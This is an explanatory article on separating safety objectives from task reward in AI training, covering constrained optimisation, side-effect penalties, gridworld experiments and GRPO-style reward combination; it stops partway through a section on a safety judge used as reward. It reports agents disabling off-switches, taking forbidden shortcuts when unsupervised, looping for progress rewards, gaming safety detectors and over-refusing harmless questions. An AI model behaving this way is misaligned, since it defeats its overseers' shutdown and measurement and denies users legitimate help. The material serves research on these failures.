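# Separating safety objectives from task reward in AI training, and how trained policies exploit the split

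## What it means to separate safety from task reward

Developers often train an AI system with two signals, one that rewards doing the task well and one that penalizes harm. They can combine these in several ways: subtract a penalty from the reward, add two weighted scores, set a limit on harm, rank safety strictly above the task, hand safety to a second system, or have one system commit to its behaviour first and train another in response. Under each arrangement, the behaviour that scores best isn't always the one the developers intended.

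Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system acts, receives a numerical reward, and changes to get more of it. A *policy* is the trained system seen as a rule that assigns probabilities to actions in each situation. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, introduces the idea with a thermostat. The situation is the room's temperature, the actions are turning the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. The thermostat starts by switching the heater more or less at random. Over many trials, its policy shifts towards a sensible rule, such as "on below 70, off otherwise", because that rule receives more reward.

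The *task reward* is the score for doing the job, which training tries to increase. A *safety signal* is any separate score, cost, filter or penalty that designers add to capture harm. For the thermostat, it might count the minutes in which the heater draws more current than the wiring can carry. The *true safety criterion* is the outcome the designer wants, in this case that the house doesn't burn down, and the count of minutes is only a proxy for it.

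### Training a language model against a reward model

For a chatbot, the situation is the user's prompt and the whole answer counts as a single action. Nobody has a thermometer for good answers, so developers build one. Human raters look at pairs of answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer, and a second network, the *reward model*, learns to give the preferred answer a higher score. The usual assumption is that the difference in scores fixes the odds:

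$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R(y_1)-R(y_2))}}$$

Equal scores predict that raters will choose each answer half the time, and a lead of 2 predicts that they will choose the higher-scoring answer about 88% of the time. A *cost model* works the same way but scores harm, so more harmful answers get higher scores.

Developers then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. They rarely let it chase the score without restraint, because the reward model learned from a limited range of answers. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes the usual course of events: early in training a higher score goes with better answers, but once the policy has moved into unfamiliar territory, superficial marks of quality dominate the score. The common remedy is a charge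 for drifting away from the starting model, the KL penalty (after Kullback and Leibler, whose measure of the difference between two probability distributions it uses). The objective becomes

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\,\big(r(x,y)\big) \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $r$ the reward model's score, $\pi$ the policy in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the model it started from. The KL term takes the answers that the new policy gives and averages the logarithm of how much likelier each has become. It is large when the policy favours answers that the starting model would hardly ever have produced. The number $\beta$ sets the price of drift.

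Lambert derives the exact policy that maximises this expression. It multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. If the starting model is equally likely to give two answers and the reward model scores one of them 2 points higher, that answer ends up about 7 times as likely as the other when $\beta = 1$, and about 55 times as likely when $\beta = 0.5$. Small changes in $\beta$ and small errors in the reward model therefore have a large effect on the probabilities.

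The KL penalty measures how far a policy has moved from its starting model, regardless of whether its outputs are harmful, so it isn't a safety signal. If the starting model explains how to make a nerve agent, the policy incurs no penalty for continuing to do so. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty a "last-resort hedge", which limits how far a flawed reward can move the policy but doesn't correct the reward. It also cites recent large-scale training of reasoning models that dropped the penalty.

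### Why keep two scores

If a developer combines task reward and harm into a single number for training, that number can rise even as harm rises, provided the task reward gains enough to outweigh the harm. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, give the example of a language model that must produce no unsafe answers. If it is trained on helpfulness minus a fixed penalty for unsafe answers, it may end up giving a few of them for a modest gain in helpfulness, "a trade the formulation never states". Lowering the penalty relaxes the requirement but looks like ordinary tuning in the records, whereas an outsider can see and object to a team raising a stated limit from 0 to 1%.

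Scoring helpfulness and safety separately also helps the people who label the data. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of someone asking how to become a serial killer. One answer refuses and mentions the law, while the other is complete and well organised. A rater who may give only one verdict has to decide how to weigh safety against helpfulness, and different raters weigh them differently. When asked about the two separately, raters agreed with one another 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety. When asked for one overall preference, they agreed 61.65% of the time. The researchers' spot checks also favoured separate labels, approving at least 90% of them and under 80% of the combined ones. These gains are real but modest, and agreement isn't accuracy, because raters can agree on a narrower question and all miss the same subtle harm. Still, a model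 trained on the combined labels has to learn from inconsistencies that the labelling scheme produced.

A limit on harm is also easier to specify in advance than a penalty weight. A regulator or a manager could write down "at most 2% of answers may be harmful", but not "one percentage point of harm is worth 0.5 units of reward", since nobody knows what a unit of reward is worth until training is over. Ramirez and colleagues give the example of a network that had to have at least half its parameters set to zero. Finding a penalty weight that met the target without overshooting took seven full training runs, while a method that works on the limit directly can do it in one.

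The case for limits is weaker when the cost comes from a learned model, because the limit then applies to that model's arbitrary scale instead of a percentage. *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that the threshold often needs much tuning. Ramirez and colleagues concede that a penalty may suit a soft preference better, and that a model that meets a limit on its training data may break it on new data. Their argument covers requirements that the designer would refuse to trade away. Avoiding harm is often such a requirement, but not always, since most people would accept an occasional slightly rude answer from a much more useful assistant.

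### The constrained decision process

The standard formal setting for a limit on harm is the *constrained Markov decision process*, which *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits to a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. An ordinary Markov decision process describes a world that moves in steps. It has a set of states, a set of actions, the odds of reaching each next state given the present state and action, and a reward at each step. The constrained version adds a cost at each step and a threshold $d$. The designer's problem is then

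$$\max_\pi \; J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d$$

where $J_r(\pi)$ is the total reward that policy $\pi$ can expect and $J_c(\pi)$ the total cost it can expect. In words: among the policies whose expected cost is at or below the threshold, find the one with the highest expected reward. Cost that stays under the threshold carries no penalty at all. Training usually enforces the limit through a *multiplier*, a price per unit of cost that rises while the policy breaks the limit and falls while the policy keeps it.

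The limit applies to an expected total, which is an average, so a threshold above zero permits some harm, however it is spread across runs. A small mishap on every run and a large accident on one run in a hundred can have the same expected total. The totals also commonly include a discount factor slightly below 1, which gives later events less weight. With a discount of 0.99 per step, damage at step 500 counts for less than 1% of the same damage at the start. That weighting is hard to justify for injuries caused by a robot on a long job. Chatbot training mostly avoids the problem because one answer is one step.

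### Three policies under three rules

A designer has to choose between three hypothetical policies. Policy A earns a reward of 10 and causes harm in 4% of cases, B earns 7 and causes harm in 1%, and C earns 2 and never causes harm. We assume for now that the designer measures both reward and harm perfectly.

| Policy | Task reward | Harm | Reward minus 0.5 per percentage point | Within a 2% limit? | Place under strict priority for safety |
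|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4% | **8** | no | third |
| B | 7 | 1% | 6.5 | **yes, with the highest reward** | second |
| C | 2 | 0% | 2 | yes | **first** |

The weighted sum picks A, the limit picks B and strict priority picks C, even though the facts about the policies are the same in every column.

The penalty of 0.5 per percentage point was a guess. Any penalty below 1 selects A, one between 1 and 5 selects B, and one above 5 selects C. So a designer who wanted B could have got it from a weighted sum, by luck or by search. But if B's reward were 3.5 instead of 7, no penalty would select it, because B would beat C only at penalties below 1.5 and A only at penalties above about 2.2. The 2% limit would still select B. Ramirez and colleagues prove more generally that a fixed weighted sum can miss the best policy within a limit, whatever the weight. In deep learning, nobody can check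 beforehand whether a given problem is of this kind.

A system can also meet the limit by mixing behaviours. With the original numbers, a system that behaved like A a third of the time and like B the rest would cause harm in exactly 2% of cases and earn 8, which beats B's 7. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) notes that the best policy under a constraint may have to randomise like this. B is the best choice only if the designer has to choose one of the three outright. A designer who expected a uniformly careful system could therefore get one that meets the limit but is reckless a third of the time.

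Strict priority for safety is a *lexicographic order*, named after the way a dictionary sorts words, where the second letter matters only between words that share the first. Likewise, reward matters only between policies that are equally safe. C would therefore beat a policy with a reward of a million and harm in one case in a billion. A limit of zero would give the same answer in this example. The two methods differ when no policy is perfectly safe, because no policy then satisfies a limit of zero, but the order still selects the safest one available. Shakerinava and colleagues restrict lexicographic ordering to aims that nobody should trade off, and acknowledge that such cases may be uncommon in practice.

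### Best response

In game theory, a *best response* is the strategy that does best against whatever the other side has fixed. Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens*, use the term both for a policy optimised against a fixed opponent and for a player who moves after another has committed. In training, the designer fixes the rules, and the best response is the policy that scores highest under them. This is policy A under the weighted sum and policy C under strict priority.

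The term "best response" doesn't imply that a policy wants the reward, knows the rules or plans around them. Even a thermostat has best responses. Training makes high-scoring behaviour more probable and low-scoring behaviour less so, which pushes the policy towards the best response. *Reward hacking* means scoring well on the measured objective without doing what the designer intended. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes it in similar terms, as the result of optimisation that shifts probability towards outputs that score well but serve the real aim worse. Some systems may also reason about their own scoring, but showing that takes separate evidence.

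Training doesn't always arrive at the best response, because a policy can't learn from behaviour it never tries and the KL penalty keeps it near its starting point. We can calculate what behaviour a rule favours, but only an experiment can show whether a trained policy found it.

### A flawed rule or a flawed measurement

A designer who dislikes the result may have either of two problems. One is a flawed rule, which is the problem here. Policy A won under the weighted sum because its task reward outweighed the penalty for 4% harm. Every figure in the table was correct, so a more accurate harm detector would not have changed the result.

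Now suppose the detector misses all of A's harm, perhaps because A phrases dangerous advice politely, and records 0%. A wins under the weighted sum with a score of 10. It also passes the 2% limit and beats B on reward. Under strict priority it ties with C on recorded safety and wins the tie on reward. Tightening the limit to zero doesn't help, because A's recorded rate is already zero. The measurement is flawed, and a policy is *gaming the safety signal* when it satisfies that signal but fails the true safety criterion. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) uses the term "safety hacking" for a closely related failure, in which a system generates many answers, a learned filter discards those it scores as unsafe, and the highest-reward answer left is still harmful.

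A 2022 classification by Pan and colleagues, cited in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), fits this division fairly well. It has three kinds of misspecified reward. *Misweighting*, where the designer includes the right considerations in the wrong proportions, is a flawed rule. The other two kinds are flawed measurement. In an *ontological* error, the designer measures one thing as a stand-in for another, and in a *scope* error, the measurement covers only part of the relevant domain.

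Real cases can be harder to classify. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) makes a related distinction, between flawed reward signals and training environments with loopholes, and acknowledges that the boundary is "necessarily fuzzy". Suppose a chatbot runs commands on a computer, but the cost model scores only its final answer. The cost model may score every answer correctly and still miss that the chatbot deleted a database. One engineer might blame the rule for penalizing only text, while another might blame the measurement for leaving out the commands. If the true safety criterion covers harm by any route, the measurement is at fault, and changing the penalty, the limit or the order of priority won't make it detect the deletion.

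## Penalties for side effects

A weighted sum needs a number for harm, and often nobody can say in advance what to count. A designer who pays a robot for carrying a box across a room can add a charge for breaking the vase in its path, then one for scratching the floor, and never reach the end of the list. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, put a price on change itself. At each step the agent, meaning the system that acts, receives

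$$r(s_t,a_t) \;-\; \beta\, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1})$$

Here $r$ is the task reward, $s_{t+1}$ is the state the action led to, and $s'_{t+1}$ is a *baseline* state. The function $d$ measures the deviation between the two states. The number $\beta$ again sets the strength of the penalty, which here is for changing the world instead of drifting from a starting model.

They prefer a penalty to a hard limit because some tasks require damage. A rule that the agent must always be able to restore the starting state would forbid making omelettes, however large the reward. With a suitable $\beta$, the agent breaks the eggs because the reward for the omelette exceeds the penalty, but it walks around the vase because the detour reduces its reward by less than the penalty for breaking the vase.

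### Measuring the deviation

An obvious measure of side effects is how hard it is to get back to the baseline. Let $R(x;y)$ be the *reachability* of state $y$ from state $x$: 1 if the agent can certainly get there, 0 if it never can. A discounted version multiplies by a factor such as 0.99 for every step, so that distant states count as less reachable. *Unreachability* is then $1-R$, measured from the current state to the baseline. It is at its maximum after any irreversible act, so an agent that has broken one vase gets no further penalty for breaking ninety-nine others.

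Krakovna and colleagues' alternative, *relative reachability*, looks at every state the agent could have reached from the baseline and averages the losses over all $n$ states of the world. With $x$ for the current state and $b$ for the baseline, the deviation is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{z}\max\{0,\; R(b;z)-R(x;z)\}$$

A room with two vases has four states: both whole, only the first broken, only the second broken, and both broken. In the baseline both are whole, and the agent can reach all four states. After it breaks the first vase it can reach only two, so the deviation is 1/2. After it also breaks the second it can reach only one, so the deviation is 3/4. Unreachability would be 1 in both cases.

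This is a smaller improvement than it looks. If we extend the example to more vases, the deviation after $k$ breakages is $1-1/2^k$. The first breakage adds 0.5 and the tenth adds about 0.001, so the penalty for breaking a hundred vases is hardly larger than for breaking ten. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, with weights learned from human feedback. That might fix the problem, but it would bring back some of the work of specifying what matters, which the general penalty was meant to avoid.

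### Three baselines and their best responses

The simplest baseline is the starting state. In a test called Sushi, a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry person, who eats it when it arrives. The agent receives a reward of 50 for reaching a goal square, and can get there in the same number of steps whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt. Once the person has eaten, the agent can no longer reach any state with an uneaten dish, so it incurs a penalty. It therefore maximizes its total reward by knocking the dish off the belt before the person can eat it.

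This is *interference*, in which the agent stops a change it did not cause. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives a formal test for it. The test sets the task reward to zero, leaving only the side-effect term. If any policy then scores better than the default course of action, such as doing nothing, the term creates an incentive to interfere.

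The *inaction* baseline removes this incentive in Sushi by comparing the present state with the state that would exist if the agent had done nothing since the start. The person would have eaten the sushi in that case too, so the agent isn't penalized for it. But this baseline goes wrong when the task is to prevent something.

Suppose a vase is on the belt and will break when it reaches the end. The agent gets a single reward of 50 for taking it off, and the episode lasts 20 steps. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a deviation, and the agent receives a penalty for it at every step. Let $c$ be the penalty per step, assumed for simplicity to be constant from the moment of rescue.

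- If the agent rescues the vase at once and leaves it alone, it earns $50-20c$.
- If it rescues the vase, collects the reward and puts the vase back so that it breaks after five steps of charges, it earns $50-5c$.
- If it never touches the vase, it earns 0.

With $c=1$ the totals are 30, 45 and 0. Leaving the vase safe is never the best choice when $c$ is positive, because putting it back scores higher, and the gap grows with $c$. Once $c$ passes 10, the best choice is to let the vase break in the first place. Krakovna and colleagues call putting the vase back *offsetting*, because the agent cancels its own effect to escape the penalty. The problem comes from the penalty rule, so a more accurate representation of the vase wouldn't help.

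Relative reachability penalizes the agent for rescuing a vase because it discounts states that take longer to reach. The agent can still break the vase later, but the broken-vase states are a few steps away, and the formula treats that delay as a loss. Without discounting, the rescue incurs no penalty, so the agent has none to offset.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced the *stepwise inaction* baseline to avoid this. It compares the present state with the one that would exist if the agent had taken all its earlier actions but done nothing at the last step. The agent receives the penalty $c$ once, when it rescues the vase. By the next step, the vase is safe in both states. Leaving it alone gives a total of $50-c$, while putting it back adds a second penalty, so the best response is to rescue the vase and stop.

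The second penalty requires another change to the method, because a vase just placed on the belt is still whole, and by the time it breaks, the breakage is part of the baseline. Researchers therefore use *inaction rollouts*, in which they simulate doing nothing from both the current state and the baseline state and compare the outcomes over time.

Rollouts don't handle every delayed effect. In an example from the 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues, an agent has to open the front door to go to the store, and wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. The rollout penalizes the agent for the vase when it opens the door, whether or not it then closes it. Once the agent is outside, the vase breaks in the default outcome too, so closing the door doesn't reduce the penalty and the agent does best by leaving it open. The 2020 paper returns to the inaction baseline, under which the vase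 should still be whole, so the agent benefits from closing the door.

But closing the door is also offsetting, since the agent is undoing an effect of its own action. We want it to close the door but not to undo the rescue, and the baseline can't distinguish the two because the difference lies in the purpose of the task. A designer can include that purpose in the task reward instead. If the agent earned 5 for every step the vase stayed safe, putting the vase back would reduce its net reward whenever $c$ was below 5. The 2020 experiments didn't include the conveyor-belt vase, so they don't show whether offsetting returns with the older baseline.

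### What the trained agents did

Krakovna and colleagues trained agents in gridworlds, small rooms where the agent moves one square at a time. Besides the two belts, they used a room where a box blocks the way to the goal. If the agent takes the shortest route, it pushes the box into a corner and can't get it out again, while a slightly longer route leaves the box where it can still be moved. They compared unreachability, relative reachability and *attainable utility*, a measure based on how well the agent could still pursue a set of other goals.

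| Baseline | Sushi | Vase on the belt | Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Relative reachability and attainable utility interfere; unreachability doesn't | No offsetting | Only unreachability corners the box |
| Inaction | No interference | Most versions offset; undiscounted unreachability and undiscounted, losses-only relative reachability don't | Only unreachability corners the box |
| Stepwise inaction | No interference | No offsetting | Only unreachability corners the box |

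On the two belts, the penalty itself caused the failures. On a scale where 1 is the desired behaviour and 0 the undesired one, an agent with no penalty scored 0.8 in Sushi and 0.98 with the vase. Relative reachability with the starting-state baseline lowered the Sushi score to 0, and its discounted version with the inaction baseline lowered the vase score to 0. The box test was the only one where the unpenalised agent scored 0 and the better measures raised the score. Unreachability passed in Sushi only because the agent could never restore the starting state, whatever it did. It therefore received the maximum penalty throughout and behaved as if there were no penalty.

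*Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, which summarizes these experiments, attributes interference and offsetting to the baseline, although the choice of measure can reduce them. It attributes the box being pushed into a corner to the measure, and none of the baselines fixed it.

The passes are weaker evidence than the failures. For each penalty, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of $\beta$ between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one that scored best on a hidden measure of what the designer wanted. Designers in practice have no such measure to tune against. The combinations that scored 0, however, did so even with the best of the eight values.

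### Attainable utility preservation

Turner and colleagues start from the assumption that designers will get the reward wrong and correct it later. A correction comes too late if the agent has already wrecked the equipment, so they penalise actions that change how well the agent could pursue other goals. Their method, *attainable utility preservation*, uses a set of auxiliary reward functions. For each one, $Q_i(s,a)$ is the total reward the agent could expect if it took action $a$ now and then did its best at goal $i$. With $\varnothing$ for doing nothing, the agent receives

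$$R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\sum_i \big|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

The auxiliary goals can be random. Spilled paint, for example, interferes with any goal that needs a clean floor, so it probably interferes with the designer's intended goal too. Turner and colleagues normally used 30 random reward functions but found that five were enough.

Because the penalty uses the absolute value of the difference, it penalizes gains as well as losses. This matters when an agent has an off-switch. An agent that has been shut down can't pursue any goal, so disabling the switch counts as a gain, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage this. Using the inaction baseline, Krakovna and colleagues found that agents penalized only for lost reachability or lost utility disabled the switch, while agents penalized for any difference left it alone. However, penalizing gains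 also discourages improvements somebody might want.

Attainable utility preservation got the best outcome in each of five gridworlds, which involved a crate, a pacing human, an off-switch, a vase on a belt and a moving pallet. An earlier form of relative reachability, which used the inaction baseline and penalized only losses of reachability, failed on the off-switch and the vase. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five if it used their baseline and absolute difference. The advantage of attainable utility preservation therefore seems to come more from those two choices than from replacing reachable states with attainable rewards.

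The agent that passed every test also had a perfect model of its world and planned nine steps ahead. A version that learned without a model disabled the off-switch. In the paper's example of why this happens, the only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for each step that the agent stays on, with a discount of 0.996. The agent can expect a total of 250 if it disables the switch now, or 249 if it does nothing for one step and then disables it. The penalty is the difference between these, which is only 1. It would be 250 if disabling the switch were compared with actual shutdown.

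The penalty can also discourage the agent from finishing its task. In these gridworlds, reaching the goal ends the episode, so the agent can no longer pursue any auxiliary goal. The penalty fraction is then exactly 1, and the reward for finishing is $1-\lambda$. When $\lambda$ is above 1, this reward is negative and the best policy is never to finish, which is how the trained agents behaved. Turner and colleagues suggest lowering $\lambda$ until the agent does something useful, which at least errs towards caution. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, object that the original method offers no principled way to choose $\lambda$ for a given safety target. They adapt the penalty to language-model agents, using a weight that rises after each recorded failure.

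Doing nothing can also be a poor baseline. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where doing nothing means a crash. The crash would spill any coffee in the car anyway, so the agent would not be penalized for spilling it. Human reactions complicate the baseline further. According to a discussion of *Overcoming clinginess in impact measures*, an agent that isn't penalized for how humans react to it gains by causing its effects through them.

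Side-effect penalties are difficult to calculate in larger environments. Krakovna and colleagues found in 2020 that an exact version of their related method ran out of memory on a puzzle with three boxes and three coins. A neural-network approximation still left about one side effect per episode on that puzzle, compared with three when there was no safety term. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) reports that a single random auxiliary goal was enough to avoid many side effects in richer simulations, with modest overhead. One later design makes attainable utility preservation a separate objective in a strict ranking instead of subtracting it from the reward.

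### The gridworlds as text

The box puzzle comes from the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of nine small tests that Leike and colleagues published in 2017. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, rebuilt all nine as text for language models. The model sees a grid of characters, learns which symbol it controls and picks one of four moves. The prompt doesn't mention the goal, the rewards or any danger. Each test has an *observed* reward, which training can use, and five also have a separate *hidden* reward that tracks what the designer wanted.

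| Task | What it tests | Separate hidden reward? | Used for training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | **Side effects**: pushing a box where it can't be recovered | yes | no |
| Safe Interruptibility | Avoiding or disabling an off-switch | yes | no |
| Absent Supervisor | Taking a forbidden shortcut when unwatched | yes | yes |
| Boat Race | Collecting progress rewards without finishing laps | yes | yes |
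| Tomato Watering | Making dry plants look watered | yes | no |
| Island Navigation | Keeping out of the water | no | yes |
| Distributional Shift | Coping with a changed layout | no | yes |
| Friend and Foe | Coping with helpful and hostile agents | no | no |
| Whisky Gold | Avoiding a drink that makes later moves random | no | no |

Only Sokoban tests side effects, and Çağatan and Zhao ran it on four existing models without training them. GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5-mini and two versions of Qwen3-235B scored between 32 and 42 on observed reward and between 23 and 35 on hidden reward. The paper puts little emphasis on this gap, but hidden reward was lower for every model in all five batches of runs, which suggests that the models often left the box stuck. It is doubtful that this counts as hacking, since nobody had told the models what earned reward or that the box mattered.

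Çağatan and Zhao trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, using a method that samples several attempts from the same start and makes the better ones more likely. They used the observed reward alone, with no side-effect penalty or other safety signal, so the results show what task reward does by itself. They report average scores, not the share of runs in which a model hacked.

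Before training, all four models scored poorly on both observed and hidden reward, but the two scores diverged afterwards. In Boat Race, the 7B and 14B models settled into stepping on and off a single arrow tile, which gave an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden reward near 0. In Absent Supervisor, the 14B model reached about 40 observed and 25 hidden, while two of the three 7B runs reached about 25 observed and 10 hidden. The 14B runs on these two tasks stopped before they had fully converged.

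Neither larger models nor the standard remedies removed the gap. Çağatan and Zhao tried giving credit for individual steps instead of whole attempts, prompting the models to explore, and showing them their last ten moves instead of two. They also tried a bonus for varied choices, which changed nothing important at a weight of 0.01 and led the models to produce incoherent text at 0.1.

Çağatan and Zhao attribute all of this to a failure of exploration, in which the models find a rewarding habit early and never discover the safe behaviour. That explanation fits Island Navigation, where most models learned to walk into the water because dying quickly lost less reward than wandering for a long time, and one 14B run that did find the goal scored about 45. It fits Absent Supervisor poorly, because the shortcut carries no observed punishment when nobody is watching, and 40 is roughly the highest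 observed reward available. The 14B model had more or less found the best response, and a model that knew the safe route would have lost reward by taking it.

The same doubt applies to Boat Race. An untrained Qwen3-235B model that reasons at length before each move completed its laps and earned 24 in observed reward, barely more than the 22 from stepping back and forth. The paper estimates that 50 was possible, but this model's hidden score was already close to the maximum. If completing laps earns about the same observed reward as stepping back and forth, more exploration would do very little to shift training toward laps.

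## Safety and helpfulness scores added together

Developers of chatbots usually have some way to score harm directly, so they don't need a general price on change. A common design runs two scorers on every answer, one for helpfulness and one for safety, and adds the results:

$$r(x,y) = w_h\,h(x,y) + w_s\,s(x,y)$$

Here $h$ is the helpfulness score, $s$ is the safety score (higher means safer), and the developer fixes the weights $w_h$ and $w_s$ before training. Some developers instead multiply the scores, or use one as a gate that sets the other to zero. In each case, the training algorithm receives one number per answer.

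### What fixed weights can't select

A weighted sum of safety and helpfulness scores can fail to select a good compromise, whatever the weights. Suppose a chatbot can answer a delicate medical question in three ways, with both scores running from 0 to 1. A full answer gets 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, a refusal gets 0 and 1, and a cautious answer gets 0.4 on both. The cautious answer is efficient, meaning that neither alternative beats it on one score without losing on the other. But if the weights sum to one, it always totals 0.4, while the better of the other two totals at least 0.5. Multiplying the scores instead would select the cautious answer, since 0.4 × 0.4 is 0.16 and the other two products are zero.

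An even mix of full answers and refusals would average 0.5 on both scores and beat the cautious answer, but maximizing the weighted sum doesn't favor that mix either. With equal weights, every mix of full answers and refusals totals 0.5, so training doesn't favor an even split over any other. With any other weights, one of the extremes scores highest, so the developer can't use the weight to adjust the balance gradually as intended, only to select an extreme.

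The KL penalty makes the policy shift more gradually from refusals to full answers as the helpfulness weight rises. If the starting model gives the full answer and the refusal equally often, and $\beta = 0.1$, raising the weight from 0.45 to 0.55 increases the share of full answers from 27% to 73%. With $\beta = 0.01$, the same change increases it from almost none to almost all. A developer who fixes the weight before training therefore has to choose it from a narrow range to keep the policy between these extremes. Safe RLHF adjusts the weight during training, which is another way to do this.

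### Scoring answers against each other

Much recent training of language models uses *Group Relative Policy Optimization*, or GRPO. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt, scores them all, and rates each one against the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

The number $A_i$ is the answer's *advantage*. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. Older methods train a second network to predict how well an answer should score. GRPO uses the group's mean instead, so it doesn't need that network.

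Adding the rewards together before normalising loses some information. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows this in the smallest case, with two answers and two yes/no rewards. If the answers' total rewards are 0 and 1, the mean is 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.7071, and the advantages are −0.7071 and 0.7071. If the totals are 0 and 2, the gap and the standard deviation both double, so the advantages are the same. Training therefore reinforces an answer that earned both rewards no more strongly than an answer that earned one.

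Normalisation can also discard how much the weights differ. If every answer to a harmful prompt is either helpful or safe, and never both, helpful answers have a total reward of $w_h$ and safe ones $w_s$. After normalisation, the weights affect the advantages only through which one is larger. With a helpfulness weight of 1, a safety weight of 1.01 gives exactly the same advantages as a safety weight of 100.

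Liu and colleagues' remedy, GDPO, normalises each reward separately within the group, adds the results, and then rescales across the whole batch of prompts. Before rescaling, totals of 0 and 1 still give ±0.7071, but totals of 0 and 2 now give ±1.4142. The developer applies the weights after normalisation, so their size affects the result again.

GDPO doesn't solve every case. Liu and colleagues give an example with three answers, where one reward is (1, 1, 0) and the other is (0, 0, 1). Every total is 1, so GRPO provides no training signal for the group. They state that GDPO yields non-zero advantages here. That is true for each reward separately, but the two sets of advantages are exact opposites and cancel when added with equal weights. The harmful prompt above has the same pattern, so for safety training the developer still has to decide which score matters more.

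The experiments favour GDPO by modest margins. On a tool-calling task, averaged over five runs, it raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy from GRPO's 30.18% to 32.81%, and correct formatting from 76.33% to 80.66%. On hard competition mathematics, with a second reward for staying under 4,000 tokens, a DeepSeek model of similar size scored 29.4% with GDPO and 23.1% with GRPO. The model had scored 29.8% before training, so GDPO roughly preserved its accuracy while GRPO lowered it. GDPO also cut over-long answers from 91.5% to 6.5%. On coding problems with two rewards, its test pass rate was 1.1 to 3.3 percentage points higher than GRPO's. A simpler fix, dropping the division by the standard deviation, left the tool-calling model with 0% correct formatting.

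None of these rewards measured safety, but other projects have adopted the method, including *APE* (2026), which rewrites prompts for image generators, and *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026), which trains a model to search. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), updated since its first version, also describes the original problem, which it calls "reward collapse".

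Keeping an answer short is much easier than getting it right, and Liu and colleagues found that the models maximised the length reward first, at the expense of correctness. Lowering the length reward's weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often answers ran over the limit. They clearly ran over more often only when the weight was 0.25. Refusing is also much easier than answering a borderline question well, so refusals may respond just as little to changes in a safety reward's weight, though Liu and colleagues did not test this.

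### Why a safety score favours silence

Suppose a developer trains on the safety score alone, and sets it to one minus a judge's probability that the answer is harmful. A refusal contains nothing objectionable, so it scores close to 1. If the judge has a 1% chance of flagging each sentence of a real answer, a two-sentence answer passes 98% of the time and a twenty-sentence answer 82%. The model therefore scores highest by refusing or saying as little as possible. This can happen even if the judge makes no mistakes, because the score doesn't measure usefulness.

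Adding a helpfulness score can still leave refusal as the highest-scoring choice. Suppose a policy earns 1 point for answering a harmless prompt, loses 9 for answering a harmful one, and gets 0 for refusing. If it can't tell the two apart, it scores highest by refusing whenever more than 10% of these prompts are harmful. If 15 in every hundred are harmful, it refuses all hundred, including the 85 harmless ones. Researchers call this *over-refusal*. A heavier penalty for harm lowers the 10% threshold, but a policy that is better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones can answer more of them under the same scoring.

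*Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured over-refusal on XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound alarming, such as how to beat one's wife at checkers. After plain GRPO, one of the four models tested refused 25.6% of these questions, up from 0.4%. Another went from 1.2% to 6.4%, and the other two stayed at or below 2%. Those two also improved least on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. Results from four models are suggestive at best, but they fit the idea that some policies came closer to the best response than others.

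### Jev as a reward

*Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) tested a safety judge as the main source of reward. The judge, Jev, is a commercial model that takes a text and a fixed question about it and outputs only a probability. The researchers used it to estimate whether an answer was harmful and whether it was a refusal. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO for 300 steps, sampling eight answers to each of 32 prompts at every step. The pool of 12,000 prompts was 40% harmful, 30% borderline and 30% ordinary instructions.

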